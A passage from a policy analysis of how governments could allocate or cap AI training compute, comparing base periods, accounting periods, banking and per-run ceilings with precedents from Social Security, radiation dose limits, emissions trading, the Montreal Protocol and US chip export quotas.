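US Social Security pensions also use a person's best years, but from a whole career. The Social Security Administration first adjusts each past year's earnings for the growth of average wages since then. If average wages have quadrupled since a worker earned $10,000, those earnings count as $40,000. The agency then adds up the 35 highest adjusted years and divides by 420, the number of months in 35 years, to get the monthly average on which the pension depends. If a worker has only 20 years of earnings, the other 15 count as zero.

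Dropping the lowest years means a few years of study, illness or childcare do little harm to a worker with a long career. Each year's earnings count only up to a maximum, which also limits how much one exceptional year can add.

Congress introduced wage indexing in 1977 to correct an earlier mistake. In 1972 it had made pensions rise automatically with prices, but the formula compensated current workers twice for inflation, once through the formula and again through their rising wages. As a result, future retirees' pensions were set to grow much faster than intended. The correction left people born from 1917 to 1921 with lower pensions than slightly older people with similar earnings, and some of them campaigned against the difference for years. A government that corrects an index formula for compute could expect similar complaints from companies that the change leaves worse off.

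Social Security's rule is the only one among these precedents that adjusts for growth, so it is relevant to any long average of compute. But its method depends on slow growth. It normally adjusts earnings to the wage level of the year in which a worker turns 60, two years before the earliest retirement age, and counts later earnings unadjusted. A two-year lag matters little when wages grow by 3 or 4 per cent a year, but if compute quadruples every year, the same lag would leave every older figure at a sixteenth of its current equivalent. A 35-year average would also consist mostly of zeros for any existing company that began as an AI company.

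### Radiation doses

Radiation rules offer the clearest case of regulators trying a lifetime limit and abandoning it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body whose advice most countries follow, adopted a formula in the late 1950s for people who work with radiation:

maximum lifetime dose = 5 × (age − 18)

The result is in rem, an older unit equal to 10 millisieverts (mSv), so a worker's limit grew by 50 mSv each year from the age of 18. A separate limit of 30 mSv per quarter kept workers from receiving a large dose all at once.

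Unused allowance accumulated. A 38-year-old who had never worked with radiation had a lifetime limit of 1,000 mSv and had used none of it. The quarterly limit allowed this worker to receive 120 mSv a year. Because the lifetime limit rose by only 50 mSv a year, receiving the full 120 would use up 70 mSv of the surplus annually, and the worker could continue at that rate for about 14 years. Another 38-year-old who had received 50 mSv every year since turning 18 could receive no more than 50 mSv a year from then on.

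The formula also depended on old records. In the US version, an employer had to establish a worker's full exposure history, which might span several previous employers, before using the higher quarterly limit.

The international commission replaced the formula with a limit of 50 mSv a year in 1977. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed in 1991, reducing the most a worker could receive in one year from 120 mSv to 50 mSv. An annual limit prevented workers from saving up decades of unused allowance, and employers could check compliance from recent records. But a worker who received 50 mSv every year for 47 years would accumulate 2,350 mSv.

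The international commission recommended the present standard in 1990, after new studies of atomic bomb survivors raised estimates of the cancer risk. A worker's dose must average no more than 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The commission wanted the dose over a full working life to stay below about 1,000 mSv and to be spread fairly evenly. A worker who receives 50 mSv in each of two years must receive none in the other three.

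The commission allowed regulators to use fixed five-year blocks. Someone could therefore receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two of the next, a total of 200 mSv in four years, without exceeding the limits. The EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection prevents this by applying the average to "any five consecutive years". It also sets the normal limit for a single year at 20 mSv and allows up to 50 mSv only in special circumstances.

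Some expert advice still includes lifetime limits. In 1993 the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements recommended limiting a worker's lifetime dose to 10 mSv multiplied by their age, and the dose in any year to 50 mSv. The objection to the old formula therefore applies to lifetime totals with loose short-term limits, not to all lifetime totals.

Radiation dose resembles training compute in that regulators assume its effects add up over time. They also assume that each unit of dose adds about the same risk whenever a worker receives it, but an operation in AI training adds more ability as training methods improve. A lifetime formula for developers would also repeat the problem of the unexposed 38-year-old, because an old company that had never trained a large model could put years of unused allowance into one enormous run.

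### Pairing an average with a ceiling

The present radiation standard combines a long average with a separate limit on short periods, which is a common approach. The EU's Working Time Directive similarly limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, normally over a reference period of up to four months, but also requires 11 consecutive hours of rest a day. The average lets employers deal with busy weeks, while the daily rule prevents them from concentrating too many hours in a short period.

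The ratio of the single-year ceiling to the five-year average determines how unevenly use can be spread across years. Under the radiation standard, a worker can receive up to 2.5 times the average in one year. The average would have no effect if the ceiling were equal to it, and a ceiling of five times the average would have no effect either, since one year at that level would use up the five-year total.

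For compute, how fast a developer's use grows determines which of the two limits it reaches first. Suppose a law applied the radiation limits to compute, with one unit in place of 1 mSv, and a developer's use grew fourfold a year. When the developer reached the annual limit of 50 units, its five-year total would be only about 67 units, below the permitted 100. A developer reaches the annual limit first whenever its use roughly doubles each year or grows faster.

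The following years would be much harder for the developer. If the law applied the average to any five consecutive years and the developer always used as much as it could, its use would be:

| Year | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units used | 3.1 | 12.5 | 50 | 33.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 50 |

In year seven the developer would almost have to shut down. Once the five-year total reaches its limit, the developer can use only as much as it used in the year that has just left the window, so its use repeats the pattern of its early growth. It could avoid this by using only 12.5 units a year from year six to year nine, a quarter of its use in year five. It could then use 20 units a year indefinitely. A lower ceiling, close to the long-term average, would make such a sharp drop much less likely, as would a limit that rises with the industry's total compute.

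A radiation worker must stay within both the average and the ceiling, but a British business has to register for VAT if it meets either the yearly test or the forward-looking 30-day one. A compute threshold could also apply when either test is met, with a longer forward test to suit training runs. It might cover any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for training in the past 12 months, or expects to use more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the next 90 days. The October-to-March run in the previous section did not meet a rolling 12-month test until 1 February. It used about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 90 days, so the forward test would have covered the developer before training began.

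## Setting compute allowances: the base period and the period for using them

An allowance based on past use needs a base period and an accounting period, but the few published schemes for compute describe the total allowance and trading in more detail than either period.

### Tradable allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi would limit only inference, because they think a cap on all computing would harm research. Each year a governing body would give allowances to every company that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi would not charge for the allowances, because they fear that companies would otherwise move to countries without such a scheme.

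They describe grandfathering but prefer benchmarking, for which they use this formula:

A = O × B × C

A is the company's allowance, O is its output and B is the benchmark. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1. The governing body can raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. Bornstein and Bedi measure an AI company's output in FLOP and the benchmark in watts per FLOP, so allowances are measured in watts of electrical power. A company that needs E watts per FLOP can perform F = A ÷ E operations.

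Suppose a company performs 100 units of inference and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of inference. The company receives 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of inference, it can use 80 allowances and sell the other 20, or use all 100 and increase its inference to 125 units.

Benchmarking still needs a base period, because the governing body has to measure output over a past period. Bornstein and Bedi give the EU carbon market's two-year rolling average as an example. If a company's inference grows fourfold a year, its two-year average is 62.5 per cent of its latest year's output and about 16 per cent of what it would use in the year it receives the allowances.

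Measuring output in FLOP also rewards only one sort of efficiency. A company that redesigns its model to answer the same questions with half the operations halves its output and therefore its next allowance. It saves on electricity but gains no surplus to sell. Counting answers or tokens would reward such a redesign, but answers from small and large models are not the same product.

To show that trading reduces computing, Bornstein and Bedi model a company that chooses how many operations, x, to perform in a year. Its utility is

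u = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as the company uses more operations, and k sets how quickly. The cost of each operation is a. The company does best when one more operation reduces its error by exactly as much as it costs, which gives x = (k/a)^(1/(k + 1)). If the company can also sell unused operations at a price b, each one it performs is one it cannot sell. The real cost rises to a + b, and the best choice becomes

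x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company performs 10 units without trading and about 7.1 with trading at b = 0.01.

F does not appear in the formula for x, so the company performs 7.1 units whether its allowance covers 5 or 10. With an allowance for 10, it sells 2.9 and is better off than without the scheme. With an allowance for 5, it must buy 2.1 and is worse off. In this model, then, the base period determines who pays whom but not how much anyone computes.

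The model covers only one year, so it leaves out banking, the saving of allowances for later years, which Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would allow. It also takes the price as given, but if the governing body issued more allowances than companies wanted, the price and the reduction would both fall to zero. Finally, companies in the model cannot invest in more efficient chips, which is what the scheme is meant to encourage.

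Most importantly, the model treats F as fixed, but F rises with output under the benchmarking formula. If allowances were based on the current year's inference, a company that exactly met the benchmark would receive one allowance for each one it used and would perform 10 units, as before. A company that needed 20 per cent less power than the benchmark would perform about 11.5 units. A two-year average would only delay this effect, because each extra operation would still raise the average for two later years.

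### Auctioned permits

Christoph would cap large training runs instead of inference, and the regulator would check compliance through random audits with escalating penalties. Money from auctions could pay for audits and safety work in countries that lack them.

The number of operations allowed under the cap depends on developers' risk multipliers, which affect how many permits they need. Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP at a multiplier of 1. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at a multiplier of 1.5. A cap of 1,000 permits allows 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every developer has the lower multiplier and about 6.7 × 10²⁶ if every developer has the higher one. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below the high-stakes threshold and avoid needing permits.

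Permits can also apply to building hardware. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, countries cap their production of robots and compute and sell the permits "to the highest bidder". The public receives the revenue as a dividend. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), who quote the scheme's central provision in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find the scheme equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because the buyer pays before building anything.

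An auction removes the need for a base period within a country, but countries still have to agree on their national totals. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that this will be the hardest part to negotiate. It discusses caps per head and caps based on what each country has when it signs, and expects the US to object to the second because China leads in robots. For chips, I would expect the US to prefer the second and China to object to it, because China has about four times the population of the US but only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI data cited in *How to Catch a GPU*.

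The starting year also matters a great deal under the scenario's limit of fourfold annual growth. If each year's cap is four times the previous cap, a country that produces 10 per cent more in the starting year has a cap 10 per cent higher in every later year. If each cap is four times the previous year's actual production, a country that produces unusually little in one year permanently loses part of its allowance.

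### Chip quotas in the AI Diffusion Framework

The closest thing to a government allowance for AI compute was the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which limited exports of advanced chips. It placed almost no limits on exports to 18 close partners and kept tight restrictions on China and countries under a US arms embargo. Most other countries faced what Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* calls "multi-year quotas". The figures below come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). TPP, or total processing performance, measures chip speed.

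| Buyer | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A small buyer without special approval | 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 advanced chips | Each calendar year |
| An approved company based outside the partner countries | The equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips in each country | Cumulative, to the end of 2027 |
| An approved company based in a partner country | No more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the partner countries, and less than 7 per cent in any other single country | None |

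The small buyer's limit applied to new chips, so a buyer's annual computing could grow while the limit stayed the same. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,700 H100 chips perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. A buyer that added 1,700 chips every year would have 5,100 by the third year and could perform three times as much computation.

The multi-year quota was cumulative, with a total published for each of several dates up to the last quarter of 2027. A company that bought nothing for a year could bank its unused quota and catch up later, but it could not borrow from future quota by buying ahead of the schedule.

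The percentage limits had no reference period because they applied to a company's current computing power. A company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could place the equivalent of 250,000 outside the partner countries, and twice that if its total doubled. The fixed quotas would have needed regular updating to keep pace, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* warned that the framework's ratios and caps risked becoming obsolete.

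None of the quotas depended on how many chips a buyer had already bought, so a new company could buy as many as an older one in the same category. The quotas did depend heavily on a company's home country. There is no evidence of how they would have worked in practice, because the Commerce Department began to rescind the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that any replacement should keep country tiers but treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably.

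### Ceilings in draft treaties

Draft treaties to halt the most advanced AI development would limit the size of each model or training run, and do not allocate compute based on past use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. Governments would review the ban's threshold at least once a year and expect to lower it as training methods improve. A draft published by If Anyone Builds It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP to an international agency before starting them.

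How a uniform ceiling affects early and late developers depends on what happens to existing models. Miotti's draft would ban the possession and use of systems above the limit, so early developers would lose their lead. The training article in the other draft restricts only further training. On its own, it would leave a company with a model trained on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP permanently ahead of any newcomer, who could use only 1/500 as much compute.

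### One total shared among three firms

If a government allocates compute by past use, the choice of base period can shift more than half of a firm's allowance to its competitors. Suppose a regulator has 160 units to divide among three firms. A steady firm used 100 units in each of the last three years, a growing firm used 10, then 40, then 160, and a newcomer used 60 in the latest year and none before. Together they used 320 units in the latest year, so the regulator has only half that amount to allocate.

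Each firm receives 160 units multiplied by its share of the three firms' combined base figures. With a three-year average, the base figures are 100, 70 and 20, which add up to 190. The steady firm receives 160 × 100 ÷ 190, or about 84 units. The table gives the results for other base periods, rounded to whole units.

| Base period | Steady firm | Growing firm | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year | 50 | 80 | 30 |
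| Best single year | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Best two years, averaged | 70 | 70 | 21 |
| Three-year average | 84 | 59 | 17 |
| Average over active years only | 70 | 49 | 42 |
| Three-year average, indexed to industry growth | 103 | 47 | 10 |
| Lifetime average, if the steady firm is ten years old | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| No history, equal shares | 53 | 53 | 53 |

Using the latest year as the base period causes the least disruption, because every firm has to cut its use by half. Under the three-year average, the steady firm cuts its use by 16 per cent, the growing firm by 63 per cent and the newcomer by 72 per cent. The newcomer might have to abandon most of its plans so that the steady firm can carry on almost as before.

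A three-year average protects a firm whose latest year was unusually quiet, perhaps because it had just finished a large training run. It also limits the reward for a sudden expansion shortly before the rule takes effect. The risks that early developers took and later ones avoided are a weaker argument for the average, because the early developers have already benefited from selling their models for longer. The average also rewards scale that has since lost its importance. The steady firm gets the largest allowance, although the growing firm now uses 60 per cent more compute.

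Averaging over active years seems fairer to the newcomer, which keeps 70 per cent of its current use. But the growing firm keeps only 30 per cent, because its small early years lower its average. A firm should not receive less because it began with small experiments, yet this one would receive 80 units instead of 49 if it had done nothing for two years and then used 160 units.

A best-year rule makes no difference to these firms because none has shrunk, but it helps a firm whose use has fallen. A developer that went from 200 units to 50 would receive a share based on 200, and could sell the permits it no longer needed if they were tradable. The best-two-years rule protects a firm against one bad year, but it is still harsh on the newcomer because one of its two best years is zero.

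Under the lifetime average, the results depend almost entirely on the firms' ages. If the steady firm spent its first seven years on work that used hardly any compute, its average is 30 units a year, and the other two firms' averages are 70 and 60. These averages happen to add up to 160. The steady firm would have to cut its use by 70 per cent, while the newcomer would not have to cut at all. The steady firm would be better off closing and reopening under a new name.

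For a threshold, indexing corrects an average that has fallen behind current use. But when firms share a fixed total, indexing gives early years more weight, which favours firms that were large when the industry was small. The steady firm used 91 per cent of the three firms' compute in the first year, and its indexed allowance of 103 units is more than it now uses.

### What the shares are worth

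Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, and a permit for that much compute might sell for a similar amount when permits are scarce. If each unit in the example is 10²⁵ FLOP, using a three-year average instead of the latest year gives the steady firm an extra 34 units, worth about $240 million at that price. The growing firm loses permits worth about $150 million, and the newcomer loses about $90 million.

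In Bornstein and Bedi's model, trading would then move permits to wherever they were most useful, whatever the original shares. This is less likely with compute, because only a few companies train the largest models and they compete directly, while a market in carbon permits can have thousands of participants. The steady firm might refuse to sell to the growing firm at any price if the sale would help its rival build a better model. The initial shares could therefore affect which models each firm trains, as well as how much money it makes.

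### Doing without history

Equal shares are simple, but they ignore the size of each firm. In the example, the newcomer could keep 89 per cent of its use and the growing firm only 33 per cent. A regulator would also have to decide who counts as a firm, since any company with a small model could claim an equal share and sell it.

Benchmarking is hard to apply to training. A steelworks produces steel, and a company running a model produces answers, but a year of research may produce one model, several or none. A benchmark based on the number of models would reward developers for training small ones. One based on test scores might be better, but it would give developers a strong reason to train for the tests.

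An auction is the cleanest way to avoid rewarding past scale. A start-up with enough money can compete on its first day, and the public receives the value of the permits. At $7 million a unit, 160 units would raise $1.12 billion. But the firms with the most money may also be the ones that grew large early. A sudden auction also disrupts all existing firms, because they must pay for permits they did not previously need.

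A gradual change would avoid the worst problems of both approaches. The regulator could base shares on each firm's compute use in the last full year before it announced the scheme, then auction an additional fifth of the total each year. By the sixth year, past use would no longer matter. A firm whose base year was unusual could ask to use a different one, as the original US rule on modified factories allowed. I think this is the best arrangement for compute, although no published proposal includes it.

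### Old base years

The gap between the end of the base period and the first year of allowances matters as much as the length of the base period. If a law uses 2026 as its base year but takes effect in 2029, a developer whose compute use grows fourfold a year would by then want 64 times what it used in 2026. In carbon markets, grandfathering gives each company its past emissions multiplied by γ, which is below one because the aim is to reduce emissions. A compute scheme meant to slow growth without reversing it would need a γ well above one.

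Regularly updating the base period causes a different problem, because once a cap is in force, a firm's use reflects what it was allowed rather than what it needed. Suppose the three firms receive shares based on their last three years, do not trade, and use everything they receive. If the regulator recalculates the shares each year, the steady firm's allowance goes from 84 units to 73, then 64, then back up to 74. The final increase happens because the growing firm's year of 160 units has dropped out of the window, not because of any change in the steady firm's needs.

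If the regulator uses only the latest year as the base period, the shares never change. The firms receive 50, 80 and 30 units, use them, and receive the same again. Trading would let the shares change a little, since a firm that buys permits one year has a larger base the next, but it would also give every firm a reason to use up permits it does not need.

### The accounting period

A calendar year works better for an allowance than for a threshold. A developer can stay below an annual threshold by splitting a training run across two years, but under an allowance every operation counts against one year or the other, so splitting the run doesn't increase the total compute the developer can use. It does allow a larger single run, because a run from July to June can draw on two years' allowances.

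Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, considers much shorter periods. He describes a budget that resets at regular intervals, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. He also describes one that resets only after an audit confirms that the developer did nothing prohibited. In that case the period has no fixed length, so a slow auditor could stop a developer's work without finding anything wrong.

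Barnett contrasts such budgets with limits on hardware, which need no accounting period. Under a limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second, a researcher could own five H100 chips and run them for as long as they lasted. He compared both kinds of limit with 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of two well-known open models. Limiting the total operations for each innovation to the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half.

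The original research on the transformer, the design used in modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and would fit easily into one month of Barnett's example budget. But excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop such innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical figure will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is a thousand months of that budget. The researchers probably used more compute than these figures show, because unpublished experiments aren't counted. But Barnett notes that they could probably have used it more efficiently, so the innovations may have required less.

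A longer accounting period gives developers more freedom over when they use their compute. With 150 units of compute for three years, a developer could use 100 in one year for a big run and 25 in each of the others. It could also use all 150 in the first year and then press the government for more. The regulator could not prove a violation until the developer exceeded the total, perhaps two years after this outcome became obvious. Interim limits, like the cumulative schedule in the AI Diffusion Framework, reduce that risk.

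### Banking and borrowing

Without banking, a developer with allowances left in December will probably use them on experiments of little value. Banking also lets a developer delay a run that is not ready, which is good for safety if the developer would otherwise rush it.

Saving allowances is a problem because compute becomes more useful over time. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. On that estimate, a unit saved for two years can do what about nine units could do at the start. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does roughly the same damage whenever it is emitted.

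Suppose a developer receives 50 units a year, uses 20 and saves 30. After four years it has saved 120 units, and with its fifth allowance it has 170. If a unit is 10²⁵ FLOP, it can train one model with 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. The run would need about 135,000 H100 chips for a year, less than a tenth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The old radiation formula likewise let workers build up years of unused exposure allowance.

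A regulator could reduce the value of saved allowances to match progress in training methods. If saved allowances lost two-thirds of their value each year, the developer's 120 saved units would be worth about 15 in the fifth year. A simpler rule would let developers carry over no more than a fifth of one year's allowance, for one year only.

Borrowing raises an enforcement problem. Neither Bornstein and Bedi nor Christoph provides for it. If a developer with 50 units a year borrows the next two years' allowances, it can use 150 units immediately but then has to stop for two years. By then it has a finished model, which the regulator cannot easily take back, and it may be bankrupt or too important to shut down. Charging interest does not help if the developer never repays. An advance of perhaps a tenth of the next year's allowance would cover a run that slightly exceeds its budget.

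### A ceiling on each run

Restricting banking does not solve the problem of very large runs. The table shows the largest single run available to a developer that receives 50 units a year and buys no others.

| Rule | Largest run, in units |
|---|---|
| Equal monthly allowances, no banking, six-month run | 25 |
| Yearly allowance, no banking, run within one year | 50 |
| Yearly allowance, no banking, run across two years | 100 |
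| One allowance for three years | 150 |
| Yearly allowance, 30 units saved in each of four years | 170 |
| Any of these rules, with a ceiling of 20 per run | 20 |

If permits can be traded, these figures could be much higher, because a wealthy developer might buy most of the industry's permits for a single run. An allowance limits total computing but not how much of it goes into one model. If the main danger comes from the most capable model, a scheme also needs a ceiling on each run, like those in the draft treaties. The treaties, however, don't limit total computing, because they allow any number of runs below the ceiling.

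The ceiling should apply to all the training a model has received, or developers could exceed it through a series of smaller runs. The draft from If Anyone Builds It defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, and does not add successive runs together. Twenty post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each stay below its post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, but would total 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above its limit for a full training run. Developers must report runs of that size, so the agency would know about them and could order a pause.

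Christoph's risk multiplier could discourage large runs without banning them if it rose with the size of the run. If the multiplier were 1 for the first 10²⁶ FLOP and 3 for the rest, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 2,800 permits of 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1,000. A rising multiplier would suit cases where larger runs are somewhat riskier, but a developer with enough money could still go ahead. If the regulator thinks nobody should train a model above a certain size, a fixed ceiling is more suitable.

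## How base periods were chosen for emissions, ozone-depleting substances, fish and milk

Governments have often divided a limited quantity among existing users according to their past activity, as in the previous section's example of three AI firms. The schemes for sulphur dioxide, greenhouse gases, ozone-depleting chemicals, fish and milk each used a different base period. Most needed exceptions, and some mistakes took years to correct.

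### Sulphur dioxide: three years of fuel use

In 1990 the US Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. Under *§ 7651a* of the U.S. Code, a power station's baseline is the average amount of fuel it burned per year from 1985 to 1987. An allowance permits the release of one ton of sulphur dioxide "during or after" a stated year, so owners can save allowances for later years but not use them early.

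For the first group of plants, EPA multiplied the baseline by a standard rate of 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU) of fuel. A plant that had burned 10 trillion BTU a year received allowances for 25 million pounds, or 12,500 US tons. This was benchmarking with past fuel use as the measure of output, so a plant with dirtier coal received no more than a cleaner one that had burned the same amount of fuel.

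The statute gives no reason for using three years, but the choice had clear advantages. An average reduces the effect of a mild winter or a long repair, and power companies had already reported their fuel use to the Department of Energy. The three years had also ended well before President George H. W. Bush proposed the programme in 1989, so no company could burn extra coal to raise its baseline.

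Some plants' allowances also depended on their emission rate in 1985 alone. Using a single year as the base is less risky for a rate than for a total, because a plant's emissions per unit of fuel depend mainly on its coal and equipment, while its fuel use depends on how often it runs.

Even a three-year average understates the normal fuel use of a plant that was closed for one of the years. If a plant normally burned 10 trillion BTU a year but was shut throughout 1986, its average would be only 6.7 trillion. The law therefore lets EPA leave out shutdowns of four months or longer and adjust the baseline for accidents that caused long outages. EPA had until the end of 1991 to correct errors in the data for the later group of plants, and owners could not challenge those corrections in court.

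Under *§ 7651d* of the U.S. Code, owners of some cleaner plants could replace actual fuel use in the baseline with the amount the plant would have burned at 60 per cent of its capacity. For a plant that had run at 40 per cent, this would increase the baseline by half. Owners had to choose by 1 March 1991, less than four months after the law passed.

Power companies saved more than 11 million allowances between 1995 and 1999, then used them gradually after the limits tightened in 2000. Saving them reduced pollution earlier than the law required. As explained in the previous section, saved compute allowances would be less benign.

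### Kyoto: one year before an economic collapse

The *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) gave developed countries a base period of one year, 1990, and an accounting period of five, from 2008 to 2012. A country's allowance, called its assigned amount, was

assigned amount = target percentage × emissions in the base year × 5

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 per cent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. It could emit 110 million in one cold year if it emitted less in the others.

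The single base year put some countries at a disadvantage. In 1990 Denmark imported an unusual amount of hydroelectric power after heavy rain in Norway and Sweden, so its own power stations burned less coal than normal. Denmark argued for years that its base was too low. The five-year accounting period did not correct the problem, but averaging the base over three years would have reduced it.

The treaty also let countries use 1995 instead of 1990 as the base year for three groups of industrial gases. Some of these gases were replacing ozone-depleting chemicals in the early 1990s, so the later year often gave a larger base. If a country's forests and land use were a net source of emissions in 1990, it could add emissions from land clearing to its base. This mainly helped Australia, where land clearing was unusually high in 1990 and later fell.

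Former communist countries could ask to use a different year or period. According to a briefing by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, Poland used 1988, Bulgaria and Romania used 1989, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987. These years came before the worst of the countries' economic decline, which gave them more room to recover.

Russia and Ukraine kept 1990 as their base year, with targets of 100 per cent of that year's emissions. Their heavy industry shrank after the Soviet Union collapsed, and by the accounting period Russia was emitting roughly a third less than in 1990 and Ukraine less than half its 1990 level. This left both with large surpluses of allowances, though they had done little to reduce emissions. Critics called the surplus "hot air", because a country that bought it could emit more without any other country emitting less.

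Governments could foresee this surplus when they met in Kyoto in 1997, because the decline was already obvious. A base year of 1995 would have removed most of the surplus, but also much of Russia's reason to join. The treaty could not take effect without Russia after the US rejected it in 2001.

Countries could also carry unused amounts into later periods. By the end of 2012 the total surplus was around 13 billion tonnes, about twice the annual emissions of the US. In Doha that year, governments agreed to cancel any part of a country's allowance for 2013 to 2020 that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010. A country with an allowance of 1,000 million tonnes and average emissions of 100 million tonnes a year would lose 200 million tonnes. The Doha changes took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

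A compute scheme could create surplus allowances, or "hot air", if it based a developer's allowances on a peak year and the developer then shrank. A growing developer would run short. If it received five times its base-year use to cover the next five years, and its use quadrupled each year, it would use up four-fifths of the allowance in the first year.

### The EU carbon market: from poor records to updated averages

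The EU Emissions Trading System gives most of its allowances to individual plants or sells them at auction. For the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government chose its own base years. Germany generally used the average of 2000 to 2002, while the UK used 1998 to 2003 and dropped each plant's lowest year.

Most governments had no independently checked records of emissions from individual plants, so they relied heavily on figures from the companies, which had an interest in reporting high emissions. Governments also tended to overestimate growth. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that emissions for 2005 were about 4 per cent below the number of allowances. Within weeks, the price of an allowance fell by more than half from around €30 a tonne.

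The 4 per cent surplus made allowances nearly worthless because companies generally could not carry them from the first phase, which ended in 2007, into the second. By the end of 2007, first-phase allowances cost a few cents each, while contracts for 2008 allowances cost more than €20.

Within a phase, companies could bank allowances and, in effect, borrow them from the next year, because they received each year's allowances in February but did not have to hand in allowances for the previous year until the end of April. A three-year accounting period therefore worked almost like a single total, with a sharp break at the end.

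From 2008, companies could carry unused allowances from one phase to the next. This prevented the price from collapsing to zero again, but it kept old surpluses in the market. After the financial crisis reduced industrial output, companies accumulated about 2 billion spare allowances, and the price fell below €5 in 2013. The EU later created a reserve that removes allowances from the market when the surplus is large.

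Since 2013 the EU has also allocated allowances differently, mostly selling them to power stations and giving them free to industry through benchmarks. A factory's free allocation depends on its historical activity level, which is its past annual output of a product such as steel or cement. For 2013 to 2020, the EU used the factory's median annual output from 2005 to 2008, or from 2009 to 2010 if that was higher. This protected factories whose output had dropped in the recession.

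The EU now updates these levels every five years. Allocations for 2021 to 2025 use average activity in 2014 to 2018, and those for 2026 to 2030 use 2019 to 2023. A factory's allocation also changes between updates if its average activity over the two preceding years differs from the historical level by more than 15 per cent.

Suppose a steelworks has a historical production level of 1,000 tonnes and the benchmark is 1.5 allowances per tonne, so it starts with 1,500 allowances. If it produces 1,080 and 1,160 tonnes in the next two years, the average is 1,120 and its allocation stays the same. If it produces 1,150 and 1,250, the average is 1,200 and its allocation rises to 1,800. Bornstein and Bedi's example of a two-year rolling average for AI seems to refer to this adjustment, which in the EU only corrects a five-year base.

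The combination works well for a factory whose output changes by a few per cent a year. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would exceed the 15 per cent limit at every check, so the two-year average would in practice become its base period.

### Ozone: base years in the future

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) initially limited developed countries' production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, to their 1986 levels. 1986 was the last full year before governments signed the treaty, so the figures were recent and hard to manipulate.

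The Soviet Union was building new plants under its five-year plan and needed an exception, so the Montreal Protocol let a country add production from such plants to its 1986 figure. The plants had to be provided for in national legislation before 1 January 1987, under construction or contract before 16 September 1987, and complete by the end of 1990. The country's consumption also had to stay below half a kilogram per person. A compute scheme could treat a half-built data centre in the same way, if the developer had signed the contracts before the government announced the scheme.

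Governments also changed the accounting period for the limits, from July to June at first to calendar years later. For the 18-month transition from July 1991 to December 1992, they set a single limit of 150 per cent of the 1986 level, so a country could use the same amount per month as before.

For developed countries, the choice of 1986 soon stopped mattering much, because the limit on CFCs fell to 25 per cent of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from agreed exceptions. An unfair base does harm for only a few years if the allowance falls quickly to zero.

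Developing countries received later limits and later base periods. The table shows how both changed as governments brought more chemicals under the treaty. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced many CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) then replaced HCFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

| Chemical | Base for developed countries | Base for developing countries |
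|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1986 | Average of 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per person if lower |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | 1991 | Average of 1995–98 |
| HCFCs | 1989, plus 2.8% of CFC use in 1989 | Average of 2009–10 |
| HFCs | Average of 2011–13, plus 15% of the HCFC base | Average of 2020–22 or 2024–26, plus 65% of the HCFC base |

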